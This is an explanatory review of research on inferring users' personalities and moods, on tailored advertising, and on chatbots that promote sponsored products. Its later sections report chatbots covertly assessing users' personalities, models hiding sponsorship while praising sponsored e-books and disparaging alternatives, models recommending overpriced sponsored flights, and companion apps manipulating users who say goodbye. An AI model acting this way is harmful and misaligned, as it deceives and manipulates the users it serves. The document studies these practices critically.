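In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels of each personality trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracy of up to 61%, with better results from longer histories and poor results for conscientiousness. With three equal groups,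 guessing would be right 33% of the time, so 61% is nearly twice the chance rate, though it is the highest figure in the range.

For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, or about 48% if the baseline was 33%. The models in all these tests are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may pick up more, but any model is limited by how much evidence of a trait the conversation contains.

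### Reading a mood

A system that infers traits accurately may not infer moods accurately. Knowing that Ruth is prone to worry may help it estimate how many bad evenings she has in a year, but not whether tonight is one of them. Kosinski and colleagues met this problem when they tried to predict satisfaction with life from Likes, and the correlation was only 0.17. They suggested that mood swings affect people's answers to the satisfaction questionnaire, while Likes build up over a long period and may reflect only long-term happiness.

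Facial expressions seem to be an unreliable guide to mood. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether people smile when happy, scowl when angry and so on. It cites an analysis of 47 studies in which the expected expression appeared in only about 19% of emotional episodes. In one study of judo fighters, only 8 of 55 winners gave the kind of smile psychologists associate with real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with other people at the time.

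People also make facial expressions without feeling the associated emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's lead author, told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019) that angry people scowl about 25% of the time, and that people also scowl when concentrating. Barrett and colleagues concluded that products sold as emotion detectors detect facial movements. They do not rule out that software could do better if it also had data on the situation and the person's habits.

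In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained audio and text models on podcast clips that outside listeners had rated for emotion, then tested them on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the audio model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings of how calm or excited a speaker was, but 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings.

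Most of the models did better at judging whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, scoring about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings. The human listeners did no better, scoring 0.30 for pleasantness and roughly zero for excitement. Agreement was similarly low in the customer service conversations in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), at about 0.21 between participants' reports of their emotions and outside readers' labels, where 0 is chance. A model that copies human observers perfectly will therefore still get many feelings wrong.

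El-Tawil and colleagues found one large exception. When speakers discussed something very important to them, a language model's score for pleasantness rose to between 0.7 and 0.8. For unimportant subjects in the monologues, it fell to nearly zero. The exact figures are uncertain because the same model judged which subjects were important, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those judgements by hand. The pattern is still plausible, since people reveal more when they talk about something like a divorce than when they talk about the weather.

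When a mood is rare, software can also be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are lonely tonight, and that software correctly flags 60 of them but also flags 20% of the other 900. Of the 240 people flagged, 180 aren't lonely, so the boot shop's line about being new in town would go mostly to the wrong people.

### When people say how they feel

Chatbots could change this, because their users sometimes state their worries outright. If Ruth types that she moved three weeks ago and has nobody to talk to, software only has to understand the sentence. In most of these tests, researchers judge a model's guesses against people's own reports, and a company that receives such a report directly has less to infer. Meta already uses conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements.

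*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) says that chatbot users rarely state directly who they are or what they like, but reveal it through everyday tasks. For example, Ruth might ask for a polite reply to her landlord and mention in passing that she has just arrived.

But a chatbot can also ask questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4. They gave the chatbot one of three instructions:

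- When it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant, the average correlation between inferred and self-reported traits was 0.12, enough to put 54% of people in the correct half.
- When it tried to get to know the user, the correlation was 0.22, or 57%.
- When it secretly tried to assess the user's personality, the correlation was 0.44, or 65%.

People found the secret assessment about as natural and pleasant as the conversation in which the chatbot just got to know them. The experiment measured traits, but a chatbot could just as easily ask how someone's week has been, which an advertiser relying on old Likes can't do.

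Software can misjudge a user's mood even when the user states it. Ruth might be joking, writing a short story, or asking on behalf of a lonely friend. Even if she sincerely says she is lonely, that information soon goes out of date, although she would still be new in town and might still need boots.

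## Does a tailored message persuade better than one good message?

Messages that match a person's personality usually persuade better than messages written for the opposite personality. Their advantage over one good message sent to everyone is smaller and less certain, and it may nearly disappear when software has to estimate the personality first.

Whether tailoring looks effective depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the boot shop shows some introverts "Leave the noise behind" and others an advertisement for group walks, and the quiet message sells more boots. This shows that the right message beats the wrong one, but the shop would not have chosen to send the wrong one. Without tailoring, it would probably test several advertisements and show everyone the winner. Tailoring can beat that only if different people respond best to different advertisements.

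### The Facebook campaigns

The gains of 40% in clicks and 50% in purchases that concerned van der Linden come from Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. The researchers ran three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used a database of users' Likes and scores on a 100-question personality test to work out the average personality of the people who had each Like. They then chose ten Likes from each end of a trait. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers" could put someone in the introverted audience, and liking "Making People Laugh" in the extraverted one.

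The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, tested matching advertisements to extraversion. The researchers wrote some advertisements for introverts and some for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Over seven days they reached 3.1 million women, who made 390 purchases. Women who saw matching advertisements were 1.54 times as likely to buy, making 151 purchases per million women compared with 98 among those who saw mismatched ones. Matching made no difference to clicks.

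The second campaign was for a crossword app and tested openness to experience. People who saw a matching advertisement were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app. The two famous figures therefore come from different campaigns, and both compare matched advertisements with mismatched ones. The researchers' counts also allow a comparison with a single message for everyone:

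| Audience | Outcome | Matched ads | Mismatched ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted women | Beauty purchases per million people | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverted women | Beauty purchases per million people | 144 | 114 |
| People low in openness | App installs per thousand people | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| People high in openness | App installs per thousand people | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Assuming the two audiences were the same size, showing everyone the introverted advertisements would have produced about 136 sales per million women. Tailoring produced 151, so it beat the better single option by about 11%, not 54%. All of that gain came from extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the extraverted advertisements and 90 after seeing the introverted ones. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

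For the crossword app, showing everyone the advertisement meant for people low in openness would have produced about 7.5 installs per thousand people, slightly more than the 7.2 from tailoring. People high in openness also installed the app a little more often after seeing that advertisement, although this difference too could easily be due to chance. Tailoring produced about 14% more clicks than the better single message, but those clicks didn't lead to more installs. Choosing the better message with hindsight slightly overstates how well it performs, but a company can also find its better message by running a test first.

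The third campaign came closer to an ordinary business decision. A games company was already advertising a puzzle game to people who liked similar games, and the researchers worked out that this audience was introverted. The company's usual text began "Ready? FIRE!" The researchers wrote a calmer version that read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" It got about 30% more clicks and 15% more installs. But everyone in the campaign belonged to the same introverted audience, so the new text may simply have been better in general. Matz and colleagues say they have evidence that general appeal was not the only reason, but it may still have been part of the reason. The text also appeals to tiredness at least as much as to introversion, so it could appeal to extraverts too.

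SmartCompany reports a further critique by Byron Sharp and other marketing researchers. They noted that click rates in the beauty campaign were below the Facebook average of about 0.9%, and that some mismatched advertisements got more clicks than matched ones. Such low click rates suggest that the advertisements were weak to begin with, and a weak advertisement is easier to improve on than a strong one. The low rates don't show that matching failed, since matched and mismatched advertisements both had them.

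### Divergent delivery

A more serious objection is that Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random, as Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018. Its software tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond. This can cause divergent delivery, in which two advertisements aimed at the same audience reach different kinds of people.

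Suppose the boot shop tests two messages on the same audience. Keen hikers buy boots 2% of the time and everyone else buys them 0.5% of the time, whatever the message says. Facebook's software shows message A to a group that is 60% hikers and message B to a group that is 40% hikers:

message A: (0.6 × 2%) + (0.4 × 0.5%) = 1.4%

message B: (0.4 × 2%) + (0.6 × 0.5%) = 1.1%

Message A appears to sell 27% more boots, although the wording made no difference. Even if B were slightly more persuasive, A would still appear to sell more.

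Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, measure the problem with a ratio, which in this example is

ρ = (odds that a person who sees A is a hiker) ÷ (odds that a person who sees B is a hiker)

Here ρ = (0.6/0.4) ÷ (0.4/0.6) = 2.25. A fair comparison needs ρ = 1 for every characteristic that affects buying. The shop can't check this, because the platform has far more data about the people than it reports.

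Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery when they tested job advertisements with the City of Detroit. They used Facebook's testing tool, which randomly assigns each person an advertisement they are eligible to see. The delivery software then selects which of the eligible people see it. An advertisement for domestic violence officers, which pictured mostly women, went to an audience that was 52.2% female. The audience for a patrol officer advertisement with a man in the foreground was 47.4% female.

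The researchers had also written emotional and rational versions of the text. Women made up 50.3% of people who saw the emotional versions and 49.2% of those who saw the rational ones. The gap is small, but Braun and Schwartz could see it only because Facebook reports results by gender. Differences in interests, habits or readiness to buy could be much larger, and an advertiser would have no way to correct for them.

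Comparing each advertisement with a group that saw no advertisement doesn't solve the problem. The shop would learn how many sales message A caused among the people Facebook picked for A, and how many B caused among the people it picked for B. Both results would be sound, but they would describe different groups. Braun and Schwartz add that platforms have little reason to switch off this targeting during tests, since showing each advertisement to the people most likely to respond earns more money. The targeting is a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether wording persuades, though it may not matter to a shop that only wants to know which advertisement does better on Facebook.

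Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The first two campaigns give them some support, because each kind of advertisement did better with its matching audience. If Facebook had merely found better customers for the introverted advertisements, those advertisements would have sold more in both audiences. The software would have had to find unusually willing buyers for the matched advertisements among both introverts and extraverts.

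That could happen because the software searches separately for people who will respond to each advertisement, and it may find them more successfully when the advertisement suits the audience. The results held up when Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, but Facebook has data on much more than age. The puzzle game campaign lacks this safeguard because it compared two texts in a single audience. The campaigns are reasonable evidence that matching can matter, but they can't show how much of the gain came from the words.

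### Advertisements written by ChatGPT

Researchers can avoid divergent delivery by running their own experiments, but these usually measure what people say, not what they do. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages written by early versions of ChatGPT and the model behind it, in four studies with 1,788 people in total. They measured how people rated the messages and how much they said they would pay or donate, but nobody bought anything.

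The instructions to the model were short, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." In the first study, people compared advertisements written for the high and low ends of each trait. Extraverts tended to prefer the advertisement written for extraverts, and the pattern was the same for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities made no clear difference.

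Across all the studies, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Effects on ratings were generally stronger than effects on money. In one study, people were willing to pay about $33 more for an iPhone advertised with the extraverted message for each standard deviation they scored higher in extraversion. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone more extraverted than 84% of people. But everyone in that study saw several advertisements, which can draw attention to the differences between them. When each person saw only one iPhone advertisement, as people usually do while scrolling, matching the message to the person still improved ratings but had no reliable effect on the price people would pay.

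The fourth study is the most useful because it compared tailored messages with generic ones. The researchers already had questionnaire scores for 297 people. They picked each person's most unusual trait and had ChatGPT write two advertisements tailored to it, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. ChatGPT also wrote five generic advertisements for each product.

People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a trip to Rome were willing to spend $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both advertisements, the difference was $58. For sneakers, the gains were about $5 and $2, and either could have been due to chance. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalise than a pair of shoes, and that people think harder about expensive purchases. The boot shop's products are much more like the sneakers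 than the trip.

The Rome result is encouraging for tailoring, but the tailored advertisements differed from the generic ones in more than emotional fit. The advertisement for extraverts promised nightlife and new friends, while the one for disorganised people promised a weekend without a schedule. These are practically different holidays, so people may have valued the information as much as the emotional fit. The tailored advertisements were also longer than the generic one in the examples the researchers published.

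The generic advertisements were also a weak comparison. ChatGPT wrote them from a one-line request, and nobody tested them to find the best. A company deciding whether to build personality profiles would want to know whether tailoring beats an advertisement that has performed best in several rounds of testing. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of their effect comes from matched messages doing well and how much from mismatched ones doing badly, though they regard the fourth study as some evidence that matching itself helps.

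These people had also filled in a 30-question personality test, so the software didn't have to infer their traits. If software infers extraversion with a correlation of 0.22, the figure from the pooled studies of digital traces, people it rates one standard deviation above average would really be only about 0.22 standard deviations above average. The $33 effect would then shrink to about $7.

The models also had trouble writing for several traits at once. ChatGPT tended to write one sentence for each trait and string them together. For Ruth, that might produce an advertisement that offers her companionship and then tells her to leave everyone behind. Current models write much better than the ones in these studies and would probably combine the traits more smoothly.

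### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Reviews that pool many studies report quite different results, even though pooling should give a steadier answer. They often express the effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 if a matched message does no better than the comparison message. If about half of all people respond, an r of 0.20 would mean that 60% respond to the matched message and 40% to the comparison message.

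*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest average effect, r = 0.20, across 702 experiments with more than 206,000 people. The experiments matched messages to people's motives, such as their goals, needs and values. For example, an appeal for volunteers can stress networking to people who want to meet others, and the benefits to society to people who want to do good.

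In 2007 Seth Noar and colleagues found an average r of only 0.074 for the effect of tailored health messages on health behaviour. In the same illustration, that would be about 54% against 46%. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues say that such reviews usually find averages below 0.10 and mostly cover messages matched to characteristics such as age or beliefs about risk. Such characteristics may matter less to people than their goals and values do. The larger review also pooled behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are usually easier to change.

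The average of 0.20 also hides large differences between experiments. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found the biggest effects under three conditions:

- The comparison message conflicted with people's motives. This is the comparison between right and wrong messages again, and it makes matching look better than it would against a sensible general message.
- The researchers created the motive themselves instead of measuring one that people already had. An experimenter who has just made someone think about safety knows that safety is on that person's mind, while an advertiser usually has to guess.
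- The message matched something about the context and not a difference between individuals. The boot shop could do this without a personality profile, for instance by advertising warm boots in cold weather.

The last two conditions could help an advertiser who appeals to a passing mood and learns of it in time, but they hurt a company that wants to infer a stable personality from old Likes and use it for years.

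Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) pooled 53 experiments in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* and concluded that personalised advertisements are generally more effective than generic ones. Randhawa, in *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, describes the advantage as slight and reports no sign that journals had published only the successes. But personalised advertising includes advertisements that aren't tailored to emotions, such as one for boots that a shopper looked at yesterday.

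Only Perla and colleagues reviewed the whole process an emotional advertiser would need, which is to infer personality from digital traces and then tailor messages to it. They found that messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. After they controlled for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the combined effect of inferring and tailoring approached zero.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen even if matching works quite well. If inferred personality correlates with real personality at 0.22, and matching to real personality has an effect of 0.20, then matching to inferred personality has an effect of roughly

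0.22 × 0.20 = 0.044

This assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to how people respond to the messages. In the earlier illustration, 52% of people would respond to the matched message and 48% to the other. With the lower figure of 0.074 for tailoring, the result would be about 0.016, which few experiments are large enough to detect.

A negligible correlation can still matter to an advertiser when the outcome is rare. In the beauty campaign, matching raised purchases by 54%, yet the correlation between seeing a matched advertisement and buying was about 0.002, because almost nobody bought anything either way. So "negligible" in a meta-analysis and "50% more purchases" in a headline can describe the same data. Whether 53 extra purchases per million people are worthwhile depends on what they cost, which is a question for the field tests of sales.

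This point limits what a result near zero can show, but it doesn't support the optimistic figures. Perla and colleagues' main criticism is that many of those figures came from weak methods. Their review is also about personality, so it provides little evidence on whether a message would work on someone who had just told a chatbot how she felt.

Targeting can work even if tailoring the message gives poor results. *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who had installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension replaced targeted advertisements with untargeted ones, and their clicks on advertisements fell sharply. Showing hiking boots to people who hike is evidently worth a lot. It is unclear how much more a company gains by also adjusting the message to each hiker's personality.

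### Better messages for everyone

Language models may improve advertising without knowing anything about the reader. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested tailored and general advertisements for an imaginary phone in two separate studies.

In their first study, the researchers tested whether AI could tailor advertisements as well as people do. GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, wrote one-line advertisements for people high in openness and for people high in neuroticism. Human experts had written lines for the same traits. When 400 people chose their favourite of the four lines, the AI's lines got 51.1% of the votes and the human lines got 48.9%, effectively a tie.

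People high in openness rated the AI's openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, and other people rated it 3.71. Matching may not explain the difference, because people who enjoy novelty may be keener on new phones anyway. A better test would compare how the same kind of person responds to different advertisements.

Neuroticism, or proneness to worry, is the trait most relevant to emotional tailoring, but matching the advertisement to it did not help. After seeing the AI's matched advertisement, people high in neuroticism rated their likelihood of buying the phone at 3.77 on average, while other people rated theirs at 4.15. The difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what an advertiser targeting anxiety would want. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that anxious people may back away from messages that touch on their worries. They may also have been reacting to one poor line, since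 the study used only one AI advertisement and one human advertisement for each trait.

The openness lines were also more popular overall, with 58% of the votes. A phone company could have taken that as a reason to show an openness line to everybody.

In the second study, the researchers dropped personality altogether. They used newer models, including GPT-5, and an image generator to make complete advertisements based on four general principles of persuasion. A further 800 people each chose between an AI advertisement and a human one built on the same principle:

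| Principle | Appeal | Share who preferred the AI advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Experts endorse the product | 63.0% |
| Consensus | Many people use it | 62.5% |
| Cognition | Its features make sense | 59.5% |
| Scarcity | It may soon be gone | 51.5% |
| All four | | 59.1% |

One author, who had no training in advertising, picked the AI versions, so a professional might have chosen better ones. People who preferred the AI versions often praised the colours, the inspiring tone and how well the picture suited the text. None of these qualities required any information about the viewer.

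Meguellati and colleagues say the effects in the two studies cannot be compared directly, so the results do not establish that AI is better at general persuasion than at tailoring. The second study had newer models, pictures as well as words, different participants and a different measure. It also tested only one pair of advertisements for each principle, and it measured which advertisement people preferred, not whether they bought the phone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes earlier findings on whether language models persuade better than people as inconsistent.

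The 467 people who correctly recognised the AI advertisements as AI-made split almost evenly, with 235 choosing the AI advertisement and 232 the human one. The researchers also claim that the AI advertisements won even in this group, but they compare the AI's 50.3% share in the group with the human advertisements' 40.9% share among all participants, rather than with their 49.7% share in the same group.

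Even so, the second study supports a rival explanation for some of the gains that companies credit to tailoring. If a business replaces one dull advertisement with thousands of AI-written ones tailored to individual customers, its sales may rise because the new advertisements are better written. Better writing could also explain Persado's results with JPMorgan Chase.

A company could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning its customers to three groups. The first would get messages tailored to them, the second would get messages tailored to somebody else, and the third would get the single best message the same AI could produce after the same amount of testing. If the first group bought more than the second, matching messages to customers would have made a difference. If the first group didn't also buy more than the third, the company would have no commercial reason to keep the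 profiles for this purpose.

Political researchers have come closer to testing tailoring against a strong general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found only modest gains from personalisation beyond a well-crafted generic message, according to Meguellati and colleagues' summary. Meguellati and colleagues also report that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found GPT-4 about as persuasive as political campaign professionals, and that aligning its messages with a persona brought limited gains on average. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted* (2025) reports that people rated political advertisements matched to their openness as more persuasive than mismatched ones, even when a warning appeared, but this comparison doesn't show whether tailoring beats a strong general message.

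## Chatbots that recommend sponsored products

A chatbot told to promote certain products can get most people to choose one of them, at least when little is at stake. The best evidence is an experiment with e-books that did not test emotional tailoring separately from other kinds of persuasion.

An ordinary advertisement cannot respond to a shopper's objections. If Ruth scrolls past the boot shop's line about Saturday walks because $150 is too much, the shop never learns why. If she gives a chatbot that reason, it can reply that a cheaper pair would wear out within a year, whether or not that is true. It also selects which other boots to mention and how to describe them. A good salesperson can do the same, but Ruth knows that the salesperson works for the shop. She may take the chatbot's answer as neutral advice even when it contains a sponsored recommendation, which is a product suggestion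 made because a seller pays for it.

### The e-book experiments

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers in total, after registering their predictions. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, with an average price of $7.40, and picked one to receive after the study. Software randomly chose one in five of the displayed books to be sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

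The first experiment, in January 2026, compared three ways of shopping:

- **Search.** A normal search page put the sponsored books at the top of each page of results, without a label.
- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions for all of them.
- **Chat with persuasion.** The chatbot wrote its own descriptions. Its instructions were to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to admit it.

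The second experiment, in February, tested two variations on the persuasive chatbot. In one, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled those books "Sponsored". In the other, they instructed the chatbot to persuade subtly and avoid raising suspicion. Each person who used a chatbot got one of five models at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

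| Way of shopping | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
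| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made a difference of only 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. All five models were persuasive, with rates from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in this group, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

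People didn't seem to mind the persuasion. They rated their experience at about 4.2 out of 5 with both the neutral and the persuasive chatbot, compared with 3.8 for the search page.

### Labels and subtle persuasion

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that labels and a warning would make persuasion less effective. The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The plausible range is from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so labels may help somewhat. The groups being compared also took part a few weeks apart. Even with labels, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as with the neutral chatbot.

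After the shopping task, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books each person named that were sponsored, averaged across everyone, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most people didn't suspect the unlabelled persuasive chatbot. Only 22.3% noticed any bias, but their answers about which books it favoured were about 80% correct.

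The low score in the labelled group is harder to interpret. Someone could see "Sponsored" next to a book and still consider the recommendations fair, so the score doesn't show that most people missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people learned from the label that a book was sponsored, but didn't read the chatbot's reasons as a sales pitch because of it. In some conversations the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

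Subtle persuasion was less effective than open pushing but harder to spot. It raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 14 points over the neutral chatbot, or 40% of the increase from open pushing. People reported bias about as rarely as they did with the neutral chatbot. A company worried about its reputation might well prefer subtle persuasion despite its smaller effect.

### Whether people wanted the books

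After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. People who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books at least as often as those who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had convinced people and not just worn them down.

However, more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar. In a pilot study, nearly everyone took the money when the researchers offered $2. Most participants were evidently choosing between books they valued at less than a dollar, so they had little reason to resist a chatbot's suggestion. The study doesn't show that 61% of customers would follow similar advice about $150 boots.

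Persuasion also had no clear effect on how many people wanted to keep a book. It mostly changed which book they picked, so one publisher could gain at another's expense.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. Most people who had kept their book still kept it. In the unlabelled persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while five people switched the other way. The labelled group reacted just as strongly, although its members already knew about the sponsorship. Perhaps hearing that the study was about manipulation bothered them more than the labels had.

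### How the chatbots persuaded

Salvi and colleagues identified eleven tactics in the chatbots' descriptions of books. They used three newer language models to label the conversations and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. In the unlabelled persuasion group, the chatbots differed in how they described sponsored books and the alternatives:

- Exaggerated praise, including emotional language, was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books.
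- Links to the reader's stated tastes or reading history were 65 points more common for sponsored books.
- Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the other books.
- Flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested were 42 points more common for the other books.

Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. Provably false praise was rare, at 3 points more common for sponsored books.

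Making the alternatives look worse was more closely associated with success than praising the sponsored book. A chatbot that gave warnings about all the other books and none about the sponsored ones was about 21 points more likely to succeed than one that treated them equally. The corresponding figures were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for links to the reader's tastes. These associations don't show that the tactics caused the success, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. For example, a reader who talks at length about favourite novels gives a chatbot more tastes to refer to, and may also be more willing to take its advice.

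A chatbot describes every product in its answer, so it can make the sponsored one look better by making the others sound dull. A boot shop advertising on Instagram can praise its own boots, but it can't write its competitors' advertisements.

Much of the persuasive chatbots' influence came from the one-sided descriptions they wrote beside the books, and a website could show such descriptions without any conversation. Nobody in the experiment read the same descriptions on an ordinary search page, so the results don't show how much the chatbots' ability to answer objections helped.

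These findings show even less about emotion. The chatbots linked products to tastes that people had stated, such as a liking for slow-burning mysteries, and not to their moods. Exaggerated praise had no clear association with success, but nearly every conversation contained it, so there were few conversations without it for comparison. A word-based measure of emotional tone also had no detectable association with people's choices. To test emotional tailoring, researchers would have to give some chatbots information about the customer's mood and withhold it from others, while giving them all the same instructions to sell.

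### From free books to expensive boots

The experiments probably made persuasion easier than it would be in a real shop. All the books came from readers' lists of the best of the 2010s and 2020s, so even a poor match was likely to be a decent book. The researchers asked people not to look up the books elsewhere, and no rival seller competed for their business. Each person also used the system only once, whereas a shopper like Ruth might ignore a chatbot's next recommendation after it sold her leaky boots.

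The sponsored books were chosen at random, but a real seller would pay to promote products to people likely to want them. Salvi and colleagues think such targeting could make persuasion even more effective.

Language models will also promote products that are clearly worse value. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which 23 leading models were gently instructed to favour sponsors, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The new study repeated part of this work on twelve models and got a similar result on its main measure. These tests did not measure whether travellers would follow the recommendation and pay double.

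The same study tested requests that users could add to protect themselves. According to its title, asking for a table, which takes about 30 tokens, defeats the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models. A table presumably makes it hard to hide a price difference or leave out an alternative. But users have to think to ask for one, and most of the book buyers suspected nothing.

### Advertisements kept apart from the answer

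A chatbot can show ads without turning its answers into sales pitches, as OpenAI has promised for ChatGPT. Platforms that do this still have to decide where to put each ad and whether to label it.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these choices with 258 conversations. They inserted the same short advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, and asked people to compare the versions. The preference scores for the four positions add up to 1, so their average is 0.25.

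When advertisements had no label, people preferred those placed late in the answer (0.352) to those placed after it (0.281). With a label, the preference reversed (0.252 late in the answer, 0.364 after it). A label makes an otherwise smooth advertisement inside the answer read as an interruption.

People also said which advertisement they would click if they had to click one. Advertisements placed after the answer scored highest, with or without a label. So for labelled advertisements, the position readers liked best was also the best for advertisers. But Ai and colleagues did not measure real clicks, and people may ignore an advertisement at the end of an answer when they are free to.

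### Putting a price on persuasion

Search engines can set prices using years of records of what people clicked. Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, say that no such public records exist for advertisements inside AI answers, so they built a substitute. A language model scored each advertisement from 1 to 5 on relevance, quality of writing, novelty, credibility, urgency and warmth. The researchers then calculated how 30 imaginary readers with different personalities would respond:

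click score = writing quality × (relevance ÷ 5) × (1 + 0.5m)

m measures how well the advertisement suits the reader's personality, on a scale from −1 to 1. For instance, a novel advertisement gets a higher m for a reader high in openness. The final score is the average over all 30 readers.

Suppose Ruth asks for a lasagne recipe and the answer includes a well-written advertisement for boots that scores 4 for writing and 1 for relevance. Its total score before any personality adjustment is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8, and even a perfect match with her personality would raise it only to 1.2. In an answer about hiking boots, the same advertisement would score 5 for relevance and start at 4. Turner-Smith and colleagues deliberately kept the personality effect small, and they cite the meta-analysis by Perla and colleagues as a reason for caution. Their formula does not include the reader's mood.

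They trained a smaller model to predict these scores. When five people judged which of two advertisements was more likely to get a click, the majority agreed with the model in 92 of 100 pairs. This suggests the model ranks advertisements sensibly, but it doesn't show how often anyone would click.

The researchers then used the scores to set prices. On Instagram, a higher bid helps an advertisement win a space. In their example, a higher bid buys more attempts at writing. If an advertiser bids k, the platform writes k versions of the answer and uses the one with the highest predicted score. If x(k) is the expected score of the best version, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the advertiser's expected payment is

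p(k) = k × x(k) − [x(1) + x(2) + … + x(k)]

and the price per click is p(k) ÷ x(k). With one version the expected score was 0.621, and with two it was 0.647. An advertiser that bid 2 would therefore pay 2 × 0.647 − (0.621 + 0.647) = 0.026, or about 0.04 per click. The payment depends on how much the higher bid improved the expected score, which means that an advertiser does best by bidding what a click is really worth to it.

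With 30 versions, the score reached only 0.689, 11% higher than with one. If real clicks followed the same pattern, most of the benefit would come from a competent first draft in a relevant conversation. But the 30 versions were fairly similar, and Turner-Smith and colleagues warn that their scores are not real click rates.

### Emotional pressure from companion chatbots

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and some use emotional appeals to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps.

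The companions gave manipulative replies to 59% of the farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish and would fall to 31% with it included. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, so longer conversations could directly increase their income.

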